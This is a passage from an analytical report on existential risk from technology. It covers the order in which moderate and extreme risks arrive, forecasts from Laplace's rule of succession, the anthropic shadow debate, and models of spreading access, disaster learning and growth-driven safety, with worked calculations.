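Moderate risks are most certain to come first when the extreme technology depends on them. Sandberg gives harmless examples, such as the telescope, which required clear glass. A dangerous example is the hydrogen bomb, which needs a fission bomb to set it off. The United States destroyed Hiroshima with a fission bomb in 1945. Nine years later, its Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb released about a thousand times as much energy.

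A common cause can also make the order more certain. If both arrival dates depend on the general pace of science, faster progress brings them forward together without changing which comes first. Suppose the extreme technology arrives one standard deviation later on average. The chance that it comes first is 24% if the dates are uncorrelated and 16% if their correlation is 0.5.

Even a technology that develops in stages might cause the most harm at the start. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the American bomb project calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. The designers of the later Castle Bravo test expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom imagines a world in which the atmosphere could have ignited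 and the physicists had made a similar mistake. The first test would then have ended human history before anyone had experience with smaller dangers from nuclear weapons.

The order is less predictable when technologies develop independently. Sandberg sees no strong reason for vaccines to have come after long sea voyages. If they had come earlier, they could have prevented the huge epidemics that followed contact between Europe and the Americas. He also imagines a history in which space rockets came before nuclear weapons. Humanity might then have had settlements beyond the Earth, which would have made nuclear war less likely to cause extinction. In that case the order would have changed how dangerous nuclear weapons were, so the same technology might pose an extreme risk in one history and a moderate risk in another.

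People also have some choice over which technologies they look for. Manheim replaces the urn with a robot that searches a landscape for rewards and may fall into hidden traps. The robot can choose its direction, so it might avoid the areas that look most dangerous. Nielsen adds that the number of possible designs grows so fast that nobody will ever invent most of them, which leaves more room for choice among advanced technologies than among simple ones. But a civilisation that put much of its research into weapons would probably meet extreme risks sooner than one that drew technologies at random.

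An extreme risk could arrive first even if extreme risks tend to arrive later, because there could be more of them. Suppose the urn holds nine extreme risks and one moderate risk, and each extreme risk arrives one standard deviation later on average. The moderate risk has only a 34% chance of coming first, because any of the nine could arrive unusually early. Nobody knows the real ratio of extreme to moderate risks, so the claim that moderate risks come first depends on an assumption about that ratio as well as one about timing.

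A society can also face extreme risks before moderate ones when the technology was invented elsewhere. Bostrom suggests that the European technologies for crossing oceans and projecting force could count as a black ball for the indigenous populations of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Europeans had developed their ships and weapons over centuries, but many of these societies met them all at once.

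## What a record without disaster says about the technologies to come

The calculations so far started from known or assumed contents of the urn, but humanity has only a record in which no technology has yet destroyed civilisation. RobertHarling uses that record in a toy model to estimate the probability of a black ball in the next century, taking a black ball to mean extinction. He treats past inventions as safe draws and assumes nothing else about the urn. His estimates run from 1% to 90%, depending on what counts as a draw.

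### From safe draws to a forecast

The model uses the rule of succession, which Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace to work by Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1774. Write θ for the share of black balls in a very large urn. Laplace started from a *uniform prior*, which treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For any given θ, the chance that *n* draws are all safe is (1 − θ)^*n*. Averaging over all values of θ gives

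chance of *n* safe draws = ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)^*n* dθ = 1/(*n* + 1)

By the same step, the chance that *n* + *m* draws are all safe is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing this by the first result gives the chance that the next *m* draws are safe when the first *n* were, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The rest is the risk:

chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* draws = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

For a single draw, the formula gives a risk of 1/(*n* + 2), or about 0.4% after 250 safe draws. If that 0.4% applied to each of the next hundred draws, the total risk would be 33%. The formula gives 28%, because each safe draw lowers the estimate for the next.

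### What counts as a draw

Nobody has a count of all inventions, so the model uses stand-ins:

| One draw | Past draws | Draws in the next century | Future ÷ past | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year, since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| A year, since 1750 | 250 | 100 | 0.4 | 28.5% |
| A year of one person's life, since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 1.6 | 61.7% |
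| $1 billion of output, since 1750 | 3.94 million | 37.6 million | 9.5 | 90.5% |

The post gives the number of future person-years as both 10 × 10^12 and 10^12. Only the smaller number produces the 62% that RobertHarling reports, while the larger would give 94%. The smaller number is also more plausible, since a population of ten billion over a century amounts to 10^12 person-years.

He suspected from trying a few cases that the size of the unit hardly matters, but had no proof. Algebra shows that cutting each draw into *k* pieces changes the risk to *km*/(*kn* + *km* + 1), which approaches *m*/(*n* + *m*) as *k* grows. For the record since 1750, the risk is 27.8% with one draw per decade, 28.5% with one per year and 28.6% with one per day.

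The size of the unit does matter when the record contains only a few draws. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of another quiet decade is 67% if each draw is a decade and 52% if each draw is a year. The answers differ because the choice of unit changes the prior. Before any data, a quiet decade has a 50% chance if it counts as one draw and a 9% chance if it counts as ten. Sevilla and Erdil recommend the limit for very small units, in which the chance of no event during a time *t*, after a quiet time *T*, is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). This is Sozou's formula for an unknown constant hazard, with a mean hazard of 1/*T*.

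The choice to count draws by years, people or output matters far more than the size of the unit, because it changes the ratio of future draws to past ones. Population and output have grown so much that the next century holds more of both than the whole period since 1750. Output is the right measure if every billion dollars of it produces the same amount of invention. If scientists make the easy discoveries first, each new one costs more than the last, and counting by output overstates how many draws remain.

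The starting date matters for a similar reason. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, warns against measuring humanity's past from a recent landmark. The small number of people born since the invention of nuclear weapons is no reason to expect an early end, because there is always some recent landmark. The choice of 1750 is open to this objection, although the reason for it is that most technology is newer than that. A unit that tracked invention would remove the problem, because starting earlier would add few draws.

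Simpson counts human births instead, assuming that people alive today were born neither especially early nor especially late among all humans who will ever live. This gives the same expression, *m*/(*n* + *m*), and a risk of about 0.2% a year, or 18% over a century. That estimate covers every cause of extinction, not only technology.

### How much the prior matters

The uniform prior is more pessimistic than it looks, because it gives the first draw a 50% chance of being black. According to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, this is why the rule tends to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events. With yearly draws from 1750, the prior gives humanity only a 1 in 251 chance of having got this far without drawing a black ball. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that the prior makes a probability between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and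 0.3457, although many processes succeed only in rare edge cases.

A family of priors known as Beta(*a*, 1) shows how much depends on this. Here the probability density of θ is proportional to θ^(*a* − 1). Setting *a* = 1 gives the uniform prior, and smaller values put more weight on urns with very few black balls. With *a* = 0.1, the chance that fewer than one ball in ten thousand is black is 40%, compared with 0.01% under the uniform prior. Repeating Laplace's calculation with the new prior gives, for a long record,

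chance that the next *m* draws are safe ≈ (*n*/(*n* + *m*))^*a*

The exponent acts like a number of imaginary black balls added to the record. Laplace adds a whole one and *a* = 0.1 adds a tenth of one. If the future holds ten times as many draws as the past, the risk depends on *a* as follows:

| *a* | Chance that the first draw ever is black | Risk when *m* = 10*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 91% |
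| 0.5 | 33% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2% |

Changing *a* from 1 to 0.1 lowers the forecast based on years since 1750 from 28% to 3%, and the one based on output from 90% to 21%.

The record helps somewhat in choosing between priors. With *a* = 0.1, the chance of 250 safe draws is 55%, while under the uniform prior it is 0.4%. The safe record therefore favours *a* = 0.1 by nearly 140 to 1, and someone who initially gave the two priors equal weight would now forecast about 3.5%.

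But a short record is weak evidence under any prior. If the hazard since 1750 had been 1.2% a year, humanity would have had a 5% chance of surviving until now. Survival would then have been lucky, but not astonishingly so, and the same hazard implies a 70% risk over the next century. If the hazard should be measured per unit of output instead of per year, a rate that gave humanity the same 5% chance of surviving until now makes a black ball practically certain in the next hundred years. This supports RobertHarling's conclusion from his model that the lack of harm so far cannot by itself justify much confidence about the future.

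He also asks how to use what people know about the inventions themselves. Better ploughs and sewing machines had practically no chance of ending civilisation, so surviving them is little evidence about more dangerous technologies. The black balls may also lie deeper in the urn. Suppose, for illustration, that five past technologies could conceivably have been black balls, and that five more of that sort will arrive this century. With so few relevant draws, the forecast depends mostly on the prior. The risk of drawing a black ball this century is 5/11, or 45%, with the uniform prior and 6% with *a* = 0.1.

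### An urn without black balls

The forecaster Nuño Sempere, commenting on RobertHarling's post, says that in his experience Laplace's rule tends to give probabilities that are too high. He would assign some chance to there being no black balls at all. The uniform prior gives that possibility zero probability, so it implies that a black ball will eventually be drawn, however long the safe record.

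This complaint is much older than the urn of inventions. Wagenmakers and colleagues quote the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who observed that if 100 instances have all agreed and 1,000 remain, the rule gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against all the rest agreeing too. He found that this conflicted with how people think. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed fixing this by giving "no exceptions" its own share of the prior, for example one half, and spreading the rest uniformly.

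If the urn has no black balls, *n* safe draws are certain. Under the uniform prior they have a chance of 1/(*n* + 1). A safe record therefore multiplies the odds in favour of a harmless urn by *n* + 1. Starting from even odds, 250 safe years leave only a 1 in 252 chance that the urn holds any black balls. The risk for the next century is then

1/252 × 100/351 = 0.11%

in place of 28%. Even someone who began with only a 1% chance of a harmless urn would cut the risk to 8%.

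However, the size of the unit now matters a great deal. These are the forecasts from the record since 1750:

| One draw | Uniform prior | Uniform prior, with an even chance of no black balls | *a* = 0.1, with an even chance of no black balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decade | 27.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| A year | 28.5% | 0.11% | 1.2% |
| A day | 28.6% | 0.0003% | 0.8% |

Person-years, which gave a risk of 62% before, would now give about one in a trillion, though the world is the same in every row of the table. Under the uniform prior, if the urn is not harmless, a safe record becomes less likely as the draws get smaller. The same record therefore becomes stronger evidence for a harmless urn. The last column varies less because the record is less surprising when *a* = 0.1. For anyone who accepts the even chance, this makes a risk of around 1% easier to defend than 0.11%.

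That even chance is doubtful. Haldane's method suits scientific generalisations, where, as De Morgan said, we already have good reason to think that nature follows uniform laws. No known law forbids a technology that destroys its inventors. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that statistics cannot settle the question until somebody draws a black ball or the urn is empty. A safe record can still shift the odds that the urn holds no black balls, but how far depends on the alternative hypotheses.

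### Only survivors keep records

Sempere has a second objection. If the chance of extinction were really 10% a year, there would almost certainly be nobody left after 250 years, but any survivors who applied Laplace's rule would put the annual risk at 0.4%. He compares this to a magician who guesses which card someone has picked. The trick fails 51 times out of 52, but looks very impressive when it works.

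Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that leave no observers occur, because nobody is left to count them. In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 periods, 50 pass quietly, 5 bring an eruption that people survive and 45 bring one that kills everybody. Survivors therefore find eruptions in only 5 periods out of 55, or 9%, when the true rate is 5.5 times that. An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), proposes a parameter to measure the resulting overconfidence.

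Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. If eruptions had a 50% chance per period, humanity's chance of surviving twenty periods would be about 6 in a million. If they had a 9% chance, its chance of surviving would be 18%. Having survived is thus strong evidence that eruptions are rare. Survivors tend to see too few eruptions, which is a reason to raise the estimate of how frequent they are, but the fact of survival is a reason to lower it, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel. Once the number of past eruptions is known, the fact that people survived them all is evidence of how deadly eruptions are, but adds nothing about how frequent they are.

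Suppose a thousand civilisations each face a 1% yearly risk of destruction from their technologies, and another thousand each face a 0.1% risk. After 250 years, about 81 of the first group and 779 of the second remain. The 81 will underestimate their risk if they rely on their record, and they have no way of discovering the mistake. But they make up only about 9% of the survivors, so a survivor who puts the chance of being in the more dangerous group at 9% has judged it correctly. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) likewise treats one's own survival as some evidence that a large share of people survived, and points out that any statistical method can mislead people who get unusual data.

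Thomas imagines a Martian to answer the objection that no human would have been left to observe extinction. She watches Earth from a safe distance and would have seen humanity die out. If humanity survives for a long time, she can obviously conclude that the risk is low. A person on Earth knows the same facts about Earth's history, and so ought to reach the same conclusion.

In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Toby Crisford uses an example with two guns to argue that survival is evidence about the risk survived. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. Somebody picks a gun at random, points it at their own head, pulls the trigger and survives. Their survival is evidence that they picked the safer gun, so they have reason to keep it for a second round. A player who always keeps the gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who always switches has a chance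 of about 1 in 1,000.

Will Howard tried to revive the worry in a discussion opened by Rose (2024). He imagined a player who draws balls from a jar and dies if one is red. Howard argued that players would do better to stick to their prior, because anyone who survives enough rounds will decide that the jar is safe, whatever it contains. He then simulated the game, found that updating on survival was the best strategy, and withdrew the objection.

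The selection-effect argument works only under an unusual assumption. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack, which is no evidence about the diet. If the researcher had chosen the same people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Humanity would resemble the first group if there were a great many inhabited planets and if people had to think of themselves as picked at random from only those observers who live at this stage of a planet's history. Crisford finds that restriction arbitrary, and nobody in the discussion defends it. Without it, Laplace's formula needs no correction for the fact that only survivors use it.

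If survival were not evidence about the risk, people would have to forecast from the prior alone, as if *n* were zero. The risk over the next hundred yearly draws would then be 99% with the uniform prior and 40% with *a* = 0.1. Counting the record since 1750 lowers these figures to 28% and 3%.

RobertHarling gave Sempere a different answer, arguing that Bostrom's black balls need not cause extinction. If a black ball leaves most people alive, they can record it, and the selection effect may not apply. That is largely right for devastation in Bostrom's sense, but the model's 28% would then be the chance of a devastating technology, whereas the post presents it as a chance of extinction.

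He also recalled that Toby Ord had inferred a low natural extinction risk from the length of time humanity has existed. Thomas discusses a paper by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall that makes this kind of inference. In their model, humanity is a million times more likely to survive 200,000 years if the extinction rate is one in 100 million per year than if it is seven in 100,000. The record is this informative about natural risks because it is 2,000 times longer than the coming century and because asteroids and volcanoes are probably about as dangerous now as they were in the Stone Age, but neither reason applies to technology.

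### Why past successes can look easier than they were

Survival may be evidence of low risk, but the timing of past successes can reveal little about how difficult they were. The standard example comes from a line of reasoning about evolution that Brandon Carter began in 1983. The development of intelligent life from dead matter may have required several *hard steps*, such as the origin of complex cells, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. In the simplest model, the steps that took longest on Earth need not have been the hardest.

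Suppose a step has a constant rate λ of happening, and the planet stays habitable for a time *T*. The probability density for the step happening at time *t* is λe^(−λ*t*). If the step is hard, λ*T* is far below one, and this density is almost flat across the habitable window. On the few planets where the step happens in time, it is therefore about equally likely to happen at any moment, and the average wait is close to *T*/2 whatever the value of λ. When it succeeds, a step with a 4% chance of happening in the window takes 49.7% of the window on average, and a step with a one-in-a-million chance takes 50%.

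Planets that complete *k* hard steps in a row within a habitable period *T* spend an average of *T*/(*k* + 1) on each step, and have the same average time left at the end. Earth may stay habitable to complex life for about 5.5 billion years in total, with roughly one billion remaining. If that remainder is typical, there were four or five hard steps of about a billion years each. This estimate is rough because the remaining time could be a few hundred million years or several billion.

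A record of dangerous technologies can hide their difficulty in much the same way. If a technology is dangerous for thirty years, until defences catch up with it, civilisations that survive without a near miss will have seen thirty quiet years whether the risk of destruction over that period was 10% or 80%. The length of the quiet period can't help them tell which it was. Their only evidence is that they survived, which 90% of civilisations do under the moderate risk and 20% do under the extreme one. If they thought the two equally likely beforehand, they should now assign an 82% chance to the moderate risk and an 18% chance to having survived the extreme risk by luck.

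The analogy with evolution is imperfect in several ways. Life had many chances to pass a hard step, and each failure only delayed it, but a civilisation that fails to manage a black ball gets no second try. In that respect, hard steps are more like discovering a technology than managing it. Even that resemblance is limited, because people are around before an invention arrives and can see that it is taking a long time.

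There are also so many planets that even a step with a one-in-a-million chance will succeed on some of them, and observers will find themselves on those planets. In the discussion of Thomas's paper that Rose started, a commenter named Trammell argues that Earth's long history is growing evidence that Earth is hospitable, though it is no reason to think that other planets are. Only the conclusion about Earth is needed for a forecast of the next century.

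For technologies that already exist, Sempere would rather work out how each could cause extinction, using close calls such as those with nuclear weapons. Near misses can show whether humanity was safe or only lucky, which the number of years without disaster cannot.

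## Models in which access, speed and protection change over time

A record without disaster is even weaker evidence if the danger is growing. So far this report has treated each technology's hazard as fixed, but a technology that only three governments can build today may be within reach of thousands of laboratories in twenty years, and defences may improve in the meantime. Several models therefore estimate the risk year by year.

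### A fixed number of actors

In 2017 a researcher named Sotos proposed that dangerous biotechnology might explain why astronomers have found no civilisations beyond Earth. As Shovelain and Turchin describe his model, there are *n* actors, such as laboratories or states, and each has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year. Then

chance of catastrophe within *T* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*)

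With 100 actors and a *p* of one in 100,000, the yearly risk is about 0.1%. The chance of catastrophe reaches 10% after about 100 years, 50% after 700 and 95% after 3,000. When risks are this small, the yearly risk is roughly *n* times *p*, so 100 laboratories together pose about the same risk as one laboratory whose *p* is 100 times as high. Dividing either *n* or *p* by ten makes each of these periods about ten times as long.

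### When access spreads

Shovelain and Turchin object that technological civilisations change over time. As equipment gets cheaper, more people can afford it. They calculate from the distribution of wealth in the United States that halving a price roughly triples the number of people who can pay it. Their main example starts with one actor, the number of actors grows as e^(0.5*t*), and *p* is again 0.00001.

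Their formula gives a 99% chance of catastrophe by year 20, which is too high. It multiplies the latest number of actors by the whole time elapsed, as if all 22,000 actors of year 20 had been active since the beginning. (A note left in the draft asks why the calculation needs a product over the years instead of a simple substitution. This is the reason.) Adding up the risk as it arises gives

accumulated risk = *p* ∫₀^*t* e^(0.5*s*) d*s* = 2*p*(e^(0.5*t*) − 1)

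chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−accumulated risk)

At year 20 the accumulated risk is 0.44 and the chance of catastrophe is 36%.

| Year | Actors | Draft's formula | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 2,981 | 38% | 6% |
| 20 | 22,026 | 99% | 36% |
| 24 | 162,755 | over 99.9% | 96% |

The correction delays the rise by about four years but leaves it nearly as steep, with the chance still going from 5% to 95% in about eight years. The draft also describes this growth as a doubling every two years, but e^(0.5*t*) doubles every 1.4 years. With a true two-year doubling, the rise lasts about twelve years, from year 22 to year 33. In both cases it takes about six doublings. Shovelain and Turchin's idea of a "dangerous decade" therefore still holds, although their suggestion that it could start in the 2020s depends on numbers they chose for illustration.

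If every actor becomes ten times as careful, the 95% date in Sotos's model moves from 3,000 years to 30,000. With exponential growth, it moves by less than five years. In that case, a single safety improvement delays the date only slightly, so protection has to keep improving at least as fast as access spreads.

Shovelain and Turchin's draft is unfinished, and parts of it deserve little weight. They ask whether the probabilities of several simultaneous kinds of risk can simply be added. They can't, since two risks of 60% would total 120%. A row of question marks takes the place of an equation for a growing number of risks. In another version of the model, each actor also becomes more dangerous over time, and catastrophe goes from unlikely to almost certain within a single doubling. But with the numbers used, one actor's yearly probability of causing catastrophe rises from 0.02% to more than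 100% in under three years. According to a note published with the draft when it later appeared on a forum, work had stopped in 2018, but the idea of faster-than-exponential growth in accumulated risk "still holds."

The weakest assumption is that the number of people able to cause a catastrophe rises as equipment gets cheaper. Shovelain and Turchin point to the falling cost of reading DNA, but reading a genome is much easier than making a pandemic. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites a book in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research, not access to materials. If so, cheaper equipment alone would spread the capability slowly. Clancy expects advances in AI to lower the skill barrier too.

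### Whether a smaller catastrophe would stop the climb

Shovelain and Turchin hope that a smaller catastrophe would halt progress before a larger one happens. This depends partly on their ratio of two or three smaller catastrophes to each larger one, but also on how quickly progress stops, because stopping it takes time.

Suppose that smaller catastrophes are always *r* times as likely as larger ones, that the number of actors doubles every *D* years, and that progress stops *L* years after the first smaller catastrophe. Once growth is well under way, the accumulated risk of a larger catastrophe also doubles every *D* years. If it is *s* when the smaller catastrophe strikes, it will be *s* × 2^(*L*/*D*) when progress stops. The probability density of *s* is *r*e^(−*rs*), so

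chance that progress stops in time = ∫₀^∞ *r*e^(−*rs*) e^(−*s* × 2^(*L*/*D*)) d*s* = *r*/(*r* + 2^(*L*/*D*))

These are the results for a ratio of 2.5:

| Actors double every | Progress stops at once | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| 2 years | 71% | 56% | 31% |
| 1 year | 71% | 38% | 7% |

On these assumptions, the hope is reasonable if access spreads slowly, but if it spreads fast, progress would have to stop almost immediately. According to Shovelain and Turchin, computer viruses multiplied a thousandfold during the 1980s, so at least one harmful technology has doubled about once a year.

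The same model supports the exception that Shovelain and Turchin make for very fast growth, when several smaller catastrophes could coincide. With a one-year doubling time and a five-year delay between the first smaller catastrophe and the end of progress, about fifteen more would typically occur during the delay. With a twenty-year doubling time and the same delay, the expected number is about 0.1.

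To prevent a larger catastrophe, a smaller one would have to take away existing capability. Stopping progress would not be enough, because the actors who already had the technology would keep it. With a two-year doubling, the yearly risk of a larger catastrophe is typically about 7% by the time the first smaller one strikes. Freezing technology at that point would hold the yearly risk constant, as in Sotos's model, but at a much higher level, with an even chance of a larger catastrophe within about ten years.

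In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If the world repeated that century enough times, they write, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

### Whether disasters teach

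A smaller catastrophe might be more useful as a lesson, though *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, gives a reason to doubt this. It argues that protection costs money now and brings its benefits much later, so leaders and countries that invest in it fall behind rivals that don't. It imagines solid evidence that a monster will wake in 200 years and destroy humanity unless people spend a large but affordable sum to stop it, and predicts that they would not spend the money.

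It allows one exception. If disasters are frequent and mild enough to leave survivors, prepared groups will regularly do better than unprepared ones. Immune systems evolved this way, because infections are common and usually survivable.

This range could be narrow, as some invented figures show. Suppose preparation costs a country 0.5% of its wealth each year and saves it from losing 20% in a disaster. Preparation then pays only if disasters come more often than once every 40 years. If they came once every 200 years, the country would spend the equivalent of its entire wealth between disasters to save a fifth of it. More frequent disasters would make preparation worthwhile, but each might also destroy civilisation. If the chance of that were 10% per disaster, the chance of surviving ten would be 35%.

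According to the essay, lessons from familiar disasters also may not carry over to new threats. This is a serious problem for the hope that moderate risks will prepare humanity for extreme ones, since the extreme technology may have little in common with earlier ones.

A commenter objects that the essay assumes almost perfect competition, and points out that the world did agree to stop using CFCs, a global, long-term problem with a fairly cheap solution. The commenter adds that groups that prepare for pandemics have fewer of them, which gives those groups some immediate advantage. The essay's author agrees that much of this could easily be right, but replies that a few threats without early warning signs would be enough to cause extinction.

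Clancy's evidence also suggests that societies respond faster than the essay implies. Funding for the American institute that studies infectious diseases rose sharply in the 1980s because of AIDS, and again in the 2000s in anticipation of bioterrorism. After May 2020, about 5% of new academic papers related to Covid-19, and there were many clinical trials even relative to the deaths the disease threatened to cause. The bioterrorism case is the most encouraging, because the money came before any mass-casualty attack. However, all three threats were diseases, so we can learn little from them about how well lessons transfer to other technologies, and we can't tell from a rise in research how far the hazard fell.

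How much would a disaster have to teach to be worth its risk? Suppose civilisation has a 90% chance of recovering from it. If an extreme risk with a hazard of 80% lies ahead, the chance of survival without the disaster is 20%. With the disaster, it is 0.9 times the chance of surviving the extreme risk afterwards, which is higher if the lesson cuts the hazard from 80% to just below 78%. If only a moderate risk of 10% lies ahead, even a perfect lesson merely breaks even. And if the disaster leaves civilisation weaker, so that the extreme hazard rises to 85%, the chance of survival falls to 13.5%. Small lessons can therefore matter a great deal before an extreme risk, but so can small amounts of damage. (This counts only the survival of civilisation, not the people the disaster kills.)

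### When richer societies buy safety

People can also protect themselves before a disaster happens. Some economists think that pollution rises and then falls as a society grows richer, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the risk of existential catastrophe could follow the same pattern.

In their model, technology *A* grows at a steady rate *g* and determines how much a society could consume. The society actually consumes a share *x* and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning risky production. The yearly risk is

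δ = δ̄ *A*^α *x*^β

where δ̄ is a constant. Risk rises with technology because α is above zero, and falls as society gives up more consumption. The model also assumes that β is larger than α. This means that a society which kept its consumption constant, and put all its gains from new technology into safety, would become safer.

A planner chooses *x* to maximise total wellbeing, discounting future wellbeing at 2% a year in the main example. While the society is poor, extra consumption is worth more than extra safety, so it consumes everything and the risk grows with technology. As the society gets richer, extra consumption adds less to wellbeing, and there is more to lose. Eventually the planner starts to give up some consumption for safety, and the risk falls.

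Whether it falls fast enough depends on a number γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. When γ is above 1, the risk eventually falls at a yearly rate of

*g*(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

and civilisation has some chance of lasting indefinitely. When γ is 1 or lower, the risk falls too slowly or levels off, and a catastrophe is certain in the end.

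Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a history that starts in 1949, with γ at 1.5, growth of 2% a year, α = 1 and β = 2. The yearly risk is 0.1% today, peaks at about 0.18% some 25 years from now, and eventually declines by 0.4% of its value each year. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. That chance depends heavily on how fast the risk declines. A risk that starts at 0.18% and falls by 0.4% a year adds up to 0.18/0.4 = 0.45 over all future time, which gives a 64% chance of survival. If it fell by only 0.1% a year, the total would be 1.8 and the chance 17%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose today's 0.1% to match a figure used in climate economics, so the 65% illustrates the model and is not a forecast.

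In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) says this is probably the best argument that the present danger is temporary, but he is not convinced. He was responding to an earlier version by Aschenbrenner alone, in which risk grew with the amount people consumed. Thorstad objects that the worst dangers, such as engineered pandemics, come from technology rather than consumption. The 2024 model addresses this objection by making risk depend directly on the level of technology.

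His next objection, which is harder to answer, is that more workers and more money cannot always buy safety, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. The later version of his paper, *High risk, low reward*, keeps the example of asteroids. Full protection would require the ability to deflect them, but the same ability could direct an asteroid towards the Earth, and mining or military uses might make that more likely than a natural impact. In the 2024 model, this objection casts doubt on whether β is larger than α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if it is not, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. They give no direct evidence that β is larger than α.

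Thorstad also doubts that real societies would choose as well as the planner. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country would prefer to let others pay for it. If the world consisted of twenty equal countries, each counting only the benefits to its own people, each would value its contribution to global safety at a twentieth of its value to the world. In a rough estimate using the simulation's parameters, serious protection would then begin about a century later, the yearly risk would peak at over 1%, and the chance of surviving indefinitely would fall from 65% to a few per cent.

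Clancy lists some evidence that rich countries shift towards safety. Health has taken up a growing share of spending and research, and in the United States the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But most of this spending protects the people who pay for it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that richer people want more safety, but doesn't establish whether countries would cooperate to provide it for everyone.

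### Risk per technology and risk per year

Whether faster progress is dangerous depends on when a technology does its harm. In Bostrom's urn model, the risk comes when a technology is discovered, so a civilisation faces it once for each new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this *transition risk*. In the Kuznets model and in Sotos's, the risk continues as long as people have the technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call *state risk*.

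Suppose a civilisation will develop ten technologies over a century. If each has a 2% chance of destroying it on arrival (a transition risk), the chance of surviving them all is 0.98^10, or 82%. Developing them in ten years instead makes no difference. Suppose instead that new technologies are harmless on arrival, but the civilisation faces a 0.2% risk of destruction each year (a state risk) until it has all ten, when it becomes safe. Its chance of survival is again 82% if development takes a century, but 98% if it takes ten years. Stopping development altogether would remove all future transition risk but leave the civilisation exposed to state risk for ever.

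Faster progress helps in the second case only because technology eventually reaches a safe level. If no level is ever safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster progress may bring it sooner. Protection also has to keep up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves over time regardless of how fast technology grows, so that the yearly risk at any given level of technology is inversely proportional to the square of time. If technology grows with the square root of time, the accumulated risk stays finite and civilisation may survive. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, the accumulated risk grows without limit and survival is impossible.

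The rate of draws can also affect transition risk, if several technologies are more dangerous arriving together than one at a time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Faster progress then raises the total risk if ζ is above 1, lowers it if ζ is below 1, and has no effect if ζ equals 1. If society responds with the best possible policy, faster progress can reduce the total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1, because more danger at once justifies more protection. This effect is strongest when one measure covers many technologies. Testing wastewater for new diseases protects against every biological experiment under way, while each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

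In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Will MacAskill said he takes seriously the possibility that AI will raise the rate of draws by driving at least a century's worth of technological development in a decade. If the century after 1925 had passed ten times as fast, the bombing of Hiroshima would have come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. MacAskill expects slow experiments and regulation to hold back some fields, but his main concern is that human decisions and institutions would not speed up at all. In the transition model, this is a reason to think that ζ is above 1. With an invented value of 1.5, developing the ten technologies ten times as fast would raise the hazard of each from 2% to 6.3% and lower the chance of surviving them all from 82% to 52%.

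### Pausing science for a year

Clancy estimates what would happen if the world stopped doing science for one year. In this model, science will soon enable small groups to engineer pandemics, and from then on everyone faces an extra probability *d* of dying each year. A pause would delay that period by a year. It would also lower incomes by about 0.25% in every later year and slow the rise in life expectancy, a little over half of which Clancy attributes to science.

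A simple version considers a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. Without the pause, both descendants spend one more year in danger, an expected loss of 2*d* lifetimes, but the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing rises by about 0.13% through higher income and 0.26% through better health. The loss equals the gain when *d* is about 0.2%. More detailed versions put the break-even point at 0.13% to 0.15%, which is equal to the risk from a disaster that kills half of humanity about every 320 years. The forecasts Clancy uses imply a much lower *d*, of 0.002% to 0.04%, so the pause would do more harm than good.

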